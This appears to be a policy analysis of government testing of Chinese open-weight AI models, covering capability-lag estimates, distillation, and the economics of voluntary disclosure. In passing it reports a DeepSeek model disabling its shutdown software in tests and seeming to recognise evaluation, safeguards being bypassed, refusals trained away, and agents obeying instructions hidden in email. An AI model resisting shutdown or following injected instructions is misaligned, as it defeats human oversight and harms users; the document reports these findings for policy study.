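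There is no public sign that the report changed Moonshot's plans, and TechInformed reported that the company later released the weights. The results gave Moonshot little reason to withhold them, since they showed that the model was well behind those American companies were already selling. The results were more useful to network defenders, who learned roughly what the model could do before anyone could download it.

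It is hard to say what would have happened if the institutes had found something alarming. They could have warned Moonshot, but the company had not promised to listen, and four days is very little time to retrain a model. They could also have asked Beijing, which has the power to stop a release, to intervene. A public warning might have done harm by drawing attention to the model just before everyone could download it.

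The opportunity to test a model before its weights are released also depends on the developer. Moonshot released its weights 11 days after launch, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August. Neither institute published a test of GLM-5.3 during those two weeks. A company that wanted to avoid early testing could release the service and the weights on the same day.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major model release, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report. The assessment would cover jailbreaks and hijacking, neither of which was in the Kimi K3 report after a week. With CAISI's current staff and budget, a 72-hour assessment would probably be little more than a few automated tests.

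### Why nobody can take released weights back

The few days before release matter so much because a developer can't undo the release. A model's weights are a set of files, and anyone who has copied them can run the model without contacting the developer again. If Moonshot deleted Kimi K3 from Hugging Face, existing copies would still work and their owners could share them.

The developer also cannot repair copies that users have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to switch. A business worried about hijacking probably will, while a criminal who likes the old version because of its faults will keep it.

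The developer also can no longer see how people use the model once they run their own copies. A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block them, ban accounts and improve its filters when someone gets round them. UK AISI points out that all of this requires control over access, which the developer permanently loses when the weights are public. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's closed models off the market. The same order would have had little effect on a model that thousands of people had already copied. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of the American economy's use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, so the government may not know whom to warn.

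People with a model's weights can often train away its refusals, so developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective, but that further training might teach the models what had been left out.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release, as people build better scaffolds for it and give it more computing time. UK AISI has shown that more computing time raises the measured ability of AI agents. An assessment from the week of release covers what the model could do with the tools available then, but people may use copies of the model for years.

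Legitimate users like these models in large part because of the same permanence. They can keep their data on their own machines, and no company can change or withdraw the model they depend on. UK AISI lists these benefits alongside the dangers, and some of its safety research depends on access to weights.

### What the tests leave out

CAISI tested every model with its trained-in refusals intact. It wrote in its GLM-5.2 assessment that it had not tested any version with the refusals removed, and that its safeguard results were therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. This omission is strange, because CAISI had the weights and needed no one's permission to make such a version. It probably makes little difference to the hacking scores, since GLM-5.2 didn't refuse those tasks. But the model did refuse some biology questions, and testing a version without refusals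 could have shown how much it knew.

UK AISI thinks its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. The underestimate may be slight for someone who uses a model unmodified, but further training can make a much bigger difference. For example, Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further to produce GLM-5.3 in about two months and, by its own measurements, more than doubled the ExploitBench score. Few groups have Z.ai's skill and computing power, but any that do could also start from GLM-5.2's weights.

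None of the four evaluations reports a search for backdoors, although looking for them is one of CAISI's duties. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Testing for hidden behaviour is one of the few direct ways to address this concern, and testers who have the weights have a better chance of finding such behaviour than they would with only a customer's access.

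Government tests after the one of Kimi K2 Thinking left out the political questions. That model had agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when it answered in Chinese but only 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. An English-speaking user would barely notice the censorship, so it is a poor general argument against using Chinese models abroad.

The institutes also chose models for their ability rather than their popularity. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point. None of the four evaluations was devoted to Alibaba's Qwen models, which far more people use. This is the right choice if the aim is to find out how close freely available models have come to dangerous abilities, but businesses learn less about the models they are most likely to be running.

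### Since August 2026

No government has published a test of a newer Chinese model. In late November, the only news item on NIST's page about CAISI was still the GLM-5.2 assessment from July. UK AISI's blog listed nothing about a Chinese model after Kimi K3, and the fuller test it had planned had not appeared there. Both institutes may have continued testing privately, particularly CAISI, which has stopped publishing its research.

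GLM-5.3 is the most obvious gap in this testing. Its developer, Z.ai, considered the model dangerous enough to delay and reported an ExploitBench score for it far above what the institutes measured for Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI have been able to download it since 28 August.

Private testers have provided a little of the missing information. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October for signs that it would escape its users' control. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, when warned of an upcoming shutdown, the model disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The group used DeepSeek's public API and received no money or special access from the company. Fangcun also found that the model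 often seemed to know it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

UK AISI has run similar tests on American models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, but its published work on Chinese models covers only hacking. These tests can be run with a model's weights alone, so the lack of an agreement with the developer does not explain the difference.

DeepSeek has meanwhile started to pay for some outside testing itself. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, published on 28 November, that the company commissioned Concordia AI to test whether the model could escape human control. Concordia found gains, but it also found that people could bypass the safeguards. V4 Pro had been out for about seven months by then, so the findings will mainly be useful for DeepSeek's next model.

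## How far untested models trail tested ones

Government institutes get early access mainly to leading American developers' models, and they can use what they find to anticipate what other developers' models will soon do. How much warning this gives depends on the capability lag, which is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of another that matches it on the same tests. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind. If the lag is six months and testers discover in April that a closed model can break into company networks by itself, defenders have what UK AISI calls "preparation time" until about October, when anyone will be able to download a model that does the same without filters.

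Defenders have already used one such period. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which was written for Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues regard GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published on 28 August, as the first comparable model available to attackers, so the head start lasted between four and five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution paid off, but other estimates are similar.

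Most of the warning that tested models give about untested ones comes from the lag between them. Early access adds only days or weeks, because developers often hand over a model shortly before release. A tester could get part of the warning by examining the leading models once they are on sale. With only a customer's access, though, the tester may underestimate what attackers could later do with an equally capable model after removing its refusals.

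### CAISI's scoring model

CAISI borrows its method from item response theory, which psychologists use to work out from exam results how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is the logistic function of the difference:

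p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all its results at once. Because every task is on the same scale, CAISI can compare models that took partly different tests.

A model's odds of success on a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capability. CAISI reports capability in points, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

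In May 2026, CAISI gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the ratio between about 11 and 18 if the errors are independent. A 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten. The Decoder described it as a tenfold jump in probability, which is impossible for a model that already solves half the tasks.

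### From points to months

CAISI converts points into time by plotting the strongest American and Chinese models by release date and fitting a trend line for each country. The eight-month figure comes from comparing V4 Pro, released in April 2026, with GPT-5, which performed about as well and was released in August 2025.

In those eight months, the American frontier gained roughly 460 points. At half that pace, the same gap would have been a lag of about 16 months. The lag can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same or grows. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that Moonshot's model was fewer months behind than its predecessors but that "the months are denser now".

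A model that trails by only a few months can still score well below the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The 3% comes from comparing a Chinese score of 81.1 with an American score of 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench. We can't convert that gap into months without knowing when American models first reached 81.1.

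### The lag on cyber

In July 2026, UK AISI measured the lag in hacking ability alone. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months based on these results, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

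V4 Pro was further behind than this range suggests. On the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it came out. UK AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep up a long plan. The 2025 figures come from internal tests of other models, so outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used other organisations' data to put the gap at four to eight months, and also found that it had narrowed over two years.

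CAISI used different tasks and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, produced a third estimate using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. It measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take a human expert. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The length of task that the best models can handle has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

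### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open model available. To judge this, Epoch recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of its benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher.

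Kimi K2.6, released by Moonshot in April 2026, shows how the two rules differ. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). It had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the strict rule, but it may have under the generous rule, because the gap of about two points is well within the uncertainty.

The table collects the estimates for models released in the first half of 2026.

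| Estimate by | Model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
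| Epoch AI | Best open model each day | General index | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, since estimates for GLM-5.2 alone run from 3.4 to almost 7 months. The choice of model also matters, because GLM-5.2 is stronger than V4 Pro and came out two months later, so it naturally has a shorter lag. The methods of measuring lag differ too. CAISI and UK AISI compare models by release date, while Epoch averages a daily lag that grows by one day each day until a better open model appears.

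None of these estimates directly compares tested models with untested ones. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, and the others compare closed models with open ones. Neither comparison covers closed models from American developers without a testing agreement, such as Meta. In Epoch's scores, Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 in April 2026, almost the same as Opus 4.6 (155.3), which was two months older. Applying the lag of Chinese models to Meta would greatly overstate the warning time.

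### Criticisms of CAISI's figure

CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro is the longest in the table. CAISI committed to a list of benchmarks in advance, which gives some protection against the political bias that The Decoder suspected. It also gave the models the same scaffolding and comparable token budgets.

Some outside evidence supports a longer lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared trends on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more heavily for public tests. The analysis also notes that private tests could overstate the gap. People who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly hosted model scores lower than it should. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights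 on its own servers.

The weighting is easier to criticise, because CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight even though abstract reasoning appears to have had only one benchmark, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. If so, the puzzles counted for a fifth of the result, while each of the three mathematics contests counted for a fifteenth. V4 Pro did badly on the puzzles and very well in mathematics. CAISI left the puzzles out when it assessed GLM-5.2 two months later, so part of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may come from the change of tests.

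The formula also assumes that a single number describes how good a model is at everything. Yet V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but 32% and 71% respectively on CAISI's hacking challenges. CAISI partly addresses this by calculating cyber capability separately. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four on cyber, so network defenders who planned around the overall figure would have expected two more months to prepare than they had.

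The size of the lead has also become a political question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing a race leads people to overreact to selective evidence of Chinese progress, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind.

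### Estimates since July 2026

Kimi K3 briefly made the lag look much shorter. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Mowshowitz had estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. The joint government test also placed it well below the frontier on hacking, though UK AISI and CAISI warned that their estimate of its overall cyber ability had a wide margin of error.

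CAISI tested another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, after Kimi K3. It published an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 17 September, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. Fasano and colleagues cite the assessment's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. NIST's page about CAISI did not list the result in late November.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That gap is longer than the four to five months that separated GLM-5.3 from Mythos Preview. The most likely explanation is that Epoch's cyber index covers a range of skills, while Anthropic was interested in writing attacks, which GLM-5.3 is unusually good at. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The two scores come from different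 setups, but Z.ai's and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were within a few points, so the comparison is probably roughly right.

A September report from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put the lag for open models in general at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months, because the US has tightened the rules under which Asian data centres rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and because American developers have made their models harder to copy. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. The nine-month figure is a projection, and nobody has yet measured a lag that long for the latest models.

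### Distillation

One possible reason for the short lag is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. It would also explain why the followers stay a few months behind, since they can't copy a model until they can use it.

Most of the evidence of distillation consists of accusations. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, The Korea Times reports. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

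The security company Graphistry went further and suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them. On CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 61% for Opus 4.8. This gap doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't rule out distillation either, because a copy is often worse than the original.

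GLM-5.3 is some evidence that a developer can catch up with the leader without directly copying its model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, so Z.ai is unlikely to have collected its answers in bulk. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's improvement to much more training on practical tasks, though it could still have trained the model on answers from other strong American models that were on sale by then.

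If distillation is a major cause, the lag should grow as American developers get better at preventing it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, but the new restrictions on chip rental came at about the same time, so a longer lag in 2027 would not show which of the two caused it.

A model distilled from a tested model, meaning trained on its answers, is likely to have similar strengths, so the government's earlier test would be a better guide to what the new model can do. The test wouldn't be a better guide to the new model's safeguards, because the developer doing the copying decides which refusals to train and users can remove them.

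### When the warning fails

Testing cooperating developers' models gives advance warning of what other developers' models might do only if the cooperating developers are ahead, and they have not always been. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, ten months before NIST announced the company's agreement with CAISI. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's strongest earlier model in the index, o3, scored 147.3. The difference is far too small to establish a lead, but Grok 4 was at least level with o3, and GPT-5 did not appear until four weeks later. During those weeks, testing the cooperating developers' released models gave the institutes no advance warning of what an xAI model might do.

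Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. The published lag is the time between releases, so it doesn't measure when a developer, or a government working with it, first had a given ability. Epoch notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models, so its figure may understate their lead. A longer lead is reassuring only if the danger comes from outside those companies. In July 2026, agents under OpenAI's own control broke into Hugging Face, and a lag of several months before other developers caught up did not protect it.

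The lag can also be too short for defenders to find a flaw, repair it and get the repair to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from security fixes for Firefox. The browser's developers had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users, who remained exposed until the update arrived. The attacks worked against six releases and cost about $1,000 each.

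Attackers can make up some of the lag by spending more. By UK AISI's estimate, a long run on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with V4 Pro, so about 70 attempts with V4 Pro cost as much as one with Opus. More computing per attempt may also help. Lyptus found that giving GPT-5.3-Codex five times as many tokens increased the length of tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At the rate of progress Lyptus measured, that gain equals about ten months of progress, longer than any lag estimate in the table. Open models may not benefit as much, since V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both stalled on long attacks.

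A particular skill may arrive well before the average lag suggests. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites as soon as it came out, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That skill is harmless, but a dangerous one could also arrive early. Biology is the most worrying case because none of the published estimates measures the lag in knowledge useful for weapons, and UK AISI says that its cyber results can't be used to infer it. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Opus 4.8 and two points below Mythos Preview. The test may just have become too easy to separate strong models, but these scores give no reason to expect several months' warning in biology.

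## What theory predicts when testing is voluntary

In the simplest economic theory of voluntary disclosure, almost every seller who knows how good its product is and can prove it does so, because buyers assume the worst about those who don't. Most of the conditions that would justify a government in making the same assumption about AI developers are missing, so a developer's absence from pre-release testing is weak evidence about the safety of its models. Testing can still make participants' models safer, but how much this lowers the overall risk depends mainly on whether people who want to do harm can switch to an untested model.

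### Why buyers should distrust silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the result with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may reveal as little as it likes but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the true number.

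Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a wider range of encounters, including those between a regulated firm and its regulator. He called the decision-maker's best strategy "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any information the other side withholds is very unfavourable. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can tell when the other side is withholding information.

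As an invented example, suppose AI developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can have an institute confirm it, and outsiders credit every silent developer with the average score of the silent group. If nobody takes part, silent developers get credit for 50, so every developer above 50 gains by showing its score. The remaining silent developers then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 gain by showing theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to take part.

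### Costs and missing results

Real firms keep plenty of information to themselves. Verrecchia (1983) explained this by adding a cost of disclosure, such as the expense of proving a claim or the advantage competitors get from the information. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition for the threshold T, the score at which a firm gains as much from disclosing as from staying silent:

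T − cost = average score of firms below T

When scores are spread evenly from zero up, the average below T is T/2. If taking part reduces a developer's credit by 10 points, then T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and outsiders credit them with 10. A developer with a score of 30 gets 20 points of credit if it takes part, twice what it would get by staying silent. A developer with a score of 15 would get only 5 by taking part, so it stays silent.

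In this example, the threshold is twice the cost of taking part, and the silent developers' average equals that cost. If the cost is 50 points or more, nobody takes part, so the silent developers' average is the average for all developers. The higher the cost, the less outsiders can conclude from silence.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information whose release wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that managers sometimes have no information and can't prove that they have none. A firm with bad news can then pass for a firm with no news. If p is the share of developers that have no result to show, and taking part is free, the threshold in the AI example satisfies:

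p(50 − T) = (1 − p)T²/200

T is about 41 when half the developers have no result. Even when only one in ten has no result, T is about 24, higher than the threshold produced by a cost of 10 points.

| Invented case | Developers with a result stay silent below | Average score of silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| No cost, everyone has a result | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Cost of 40 | 80 | 40 |
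| No cost, half have no result | 41 | 41 |
| Cost of 10, half have no result | 52 | 42 |

In the last case, about three-quarters of all developers are silent, and their average is only eight points below the average for everyone.

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine the two explanations by giving each firm its own cost, which outsiders don't know. They treat a firm without a result as one with an infinite cost. A firm discloses if its value is at least its own cost plus the credit that silent firms get. Suppose half of the developers in the example have no cost and the other half have a cost of 40. Silent developers then average about 28, so developers with no cost take part if they score above 28, and the others only if they score above 68. A developer with no cost and a score of 30 therefore takes part, while one with a cost of 40 and a score of 65 stays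 out.

Bertomeu and colleagues also found that a cost doesn't always prevent unravelling. If disastrous outcomes are common enough, buyers rate silent firms so low that disclosing is worthwhile even when it is expensive. This could apply to AI, where the worst outcomes might be catastrophic, but only if somebody penalises silent developers for that possibility. Bertomeu and colleagues tested their theory on company managers' earnings forecasts. A substantial share contained bad news, which the older theories can't explain but differing costs can.

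Very good firms may also stay silent because they don't need the credit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools were the most likely.

### What developers gain and lose by taking part

Developers that stay out of government testing rarely explain why in public, so outsiders have to infer most of their reasons. Those that take part have cited the testing as a credential, as Google did when defending Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic did when launching its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

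Developers who join also get expert help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that testing by UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This help is most useful to developers of less safe models, so it gives them a stronger reason to join, whereas the simple theory predicts that they will stay away.

The drawbacks of taking part also depend less on safety than the theory requires. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards, which is the motive Grossman and Milgrom had in mind. But the paper also warns that details of safeguards could expose security weaknesses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. A developer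 with excellent safeguards has at least as much to lose from a leak as one with poor safeguards.

For a Chinese developer, the main drawback of American testing is that it exposes an unreleased model to a rival government. Z.ai would have had good reason not to give GLM-5.3 to CAISI before release even if the model's safeguards had been the best in the world. In terms of the example, Z.ai's cost of testing may well be above 50, too high for any score to justify. We therefore can't infer anything about the model's safety from its absence from pre-release testing.

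Government pressure, on the other hand, can make it harder to stay out. The US government restricted two of Anthropic's models with export controls in June 2026, and the White House was urging Meta to join its voluntary review the same month. A company that takes part to stay on good terms with the government will probably do so whatever its safety score. Its participation is then weak evidence of safety, just as a Chinese company's absence is weak evidence of danger.

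#### Private results

Grossman's seller prints the number of apples on the box, whereas CAISI and UK AISI give their findings to the developer privately and publish only some of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four options for what the public might learn about an assessment that a developer hosts: nothing, that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Publishing nothing carries the least risk for the developer and may make more companies willing to take part, but outsiders then cannot judge whether the developer dealt with any problems the assessors found.

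Confidentiality also changes who has a reason to join. If outsiders learn only that a developer took part, they have to give all participants the same credit, so a developer with a score of 90 gains no more by joining than one with a score of 10. If joining has the same drawbacks and brings the same help for both, they will make the same choice, and outsiders can't learn anything about safety from it. But if poor results have consequences, for example because an institute passes them to agencies that can restrict a model, developers with unsafe models have more reason to stay away, and outsiders can infer more about safety when a developer doesn't take part.

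#### Who can tell that a developer refused

The public often can't tell whether a developer has withheld a model from testing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to give UK AISI access to a model before release. UK AISI also doesn't try to test every model, and the White House reportedly excludes open-weight models from its voluntary tests, so some developers that disclose no government result have none to disclose. This is the situation Dye described, and it lets a developer that refused testing pass for one that was never asked.

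The institutes know which developers they have asked, so they can infer more from a refusal than the public can. Meta's delay in June 2026 is probably the clearest public case, because the company's American competitors were already submitting models and it had no rival government to worry about. But a disagreement over terms would explain the delay as well as fear of poor results would.

#### Whether buyers care

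Unravelling also requires buyers who punish developers for silence and reward them for good results. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, 2026) tested how people choose AI systems of uncertain quality. Participants completed three kinds of tasks over ten rounds and could hand the decision in each round to one of ten AI systems. Without information about quality, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common, where properly sceptical buyers would have been much more careful.

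Participants who saw each system's accuracy avoided most of the bad systems. But even a group with full information handed over only about 58% of its decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and it did about 20% worse than if it had handed over all of them.

The researchers decided what participants could see, so the experiment shows how buyers behave but not which sellers would disclose. It also concerned accuracy, which benefits the user directly. A company choosing a model has less reason to pay for protection against biological weapons because most of the victims would be other people. If buyers don't fully reward even accuracy, a developer can't expect many extra sales from passing a government test for dangerous capabilities.

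### How companies have kept earlier promises

Companies' record on voluntary commitments also suggests that they face little penalty for staying silent. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the White House in 2023 or 2024. The scores came from 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, answered using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

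All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with CAISI. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

A company that kept a promise but published no evidence got no credit, so the scores measure openness better than safety. Openness is what matters for the theory, though. At least one company had published something on each of the questions about protecting model weights, and Wang and colleagues conclude that others could probably say more without weakening their security. If outsiders had treated silence as bad news, the other companies would have had a strong reason to publish too, but most didn't.

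The scores also don't support the idea that companies outside government testing were much less responsible. Google had no announced agreement with CAISI in 2024 and scored 77%, compared with Anthropic's 80%. The difference comes from one question out of 30, on sharing information with the government, for which Anthropic got credit and Google didn't.

Outsiders have even more trouble checking promises about safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish one, but by November 2025 eight had not, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

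Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published company frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many of the criteria came from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which partly explains the low scores. But a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done considerably better. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

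Some of the frameworks had also become weaker over time without a clear justification. Outsiders may not notice, because companies don't always announce changes. *Silent Revision* (2026) proposes measuring how often companies make unannounced changes, and the Midas Project, a non-profit, keeps a log of edits to AI companies' policies. In Grossman's theory, buyers can hold the seller to what is on the label, but a framework is much weaker evidence if the company can quietly rewrite it.

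### How much partial coverage achieves

Testing can make participating developers' models safer even if their decision to take part is no evidence of how safe their models are. The effect on total risk depends on how many people use those models for risky purposes and whether they keep using them.

Let c be the share of risky use that takes place on tested models, and r the proportion by which testing reduces the risk of that use. Let d be the share of that use that moves to untested models as a result. Assume that the untested models are just as capable and that any use that moves to them carries its full original risk. If total risk was 1 before testing, it is now:

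(1 − c) + cd + c(1 − d)(1 − r) = 1 − c(1 − d)r

The terms on the left are the risk from use that was always on untested models, the risk from use that moved to them, and the reduced risk from use that stayed on tested models. Total risk therefore falls by c(1 − d)r.

As a made-up example, suppose tested models account for 80% of risky use (c = 0.8) and testing halves the risk on them (r = 0.5). Total risk falls by 40% if none of that use moves to untested models, and by 28% if 30% of it does. If all of it moves, total risk doesn't fall at all, however good the tested models' safeguards are.

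#### Accidents and misuse

Accidents are close to the case in which no users switch to another model. Users don't want an AI agent to delete a company's files or obey instructions hidden in an email. Most won't know that a test led the developer to fix such a fault, and those who do have a reason to stay. The fix therefore protects nearly everyone who uses the model.

Some honest users leave because safeguards get in their way, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 attack. Developers can limit such departures by making safeguards more precise.

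Determined misuse is close to the case in which everyone moves to another model. An attacker doesn't care which company made the model as long as it works. If one model refuses his request, he can send it to another in a few minutes, or download an open-weight model and train away its refusals. Less determined offenders are less likely to switch, since a person who asks a familiar chatbot for help with a fraud may give up when it refuses.

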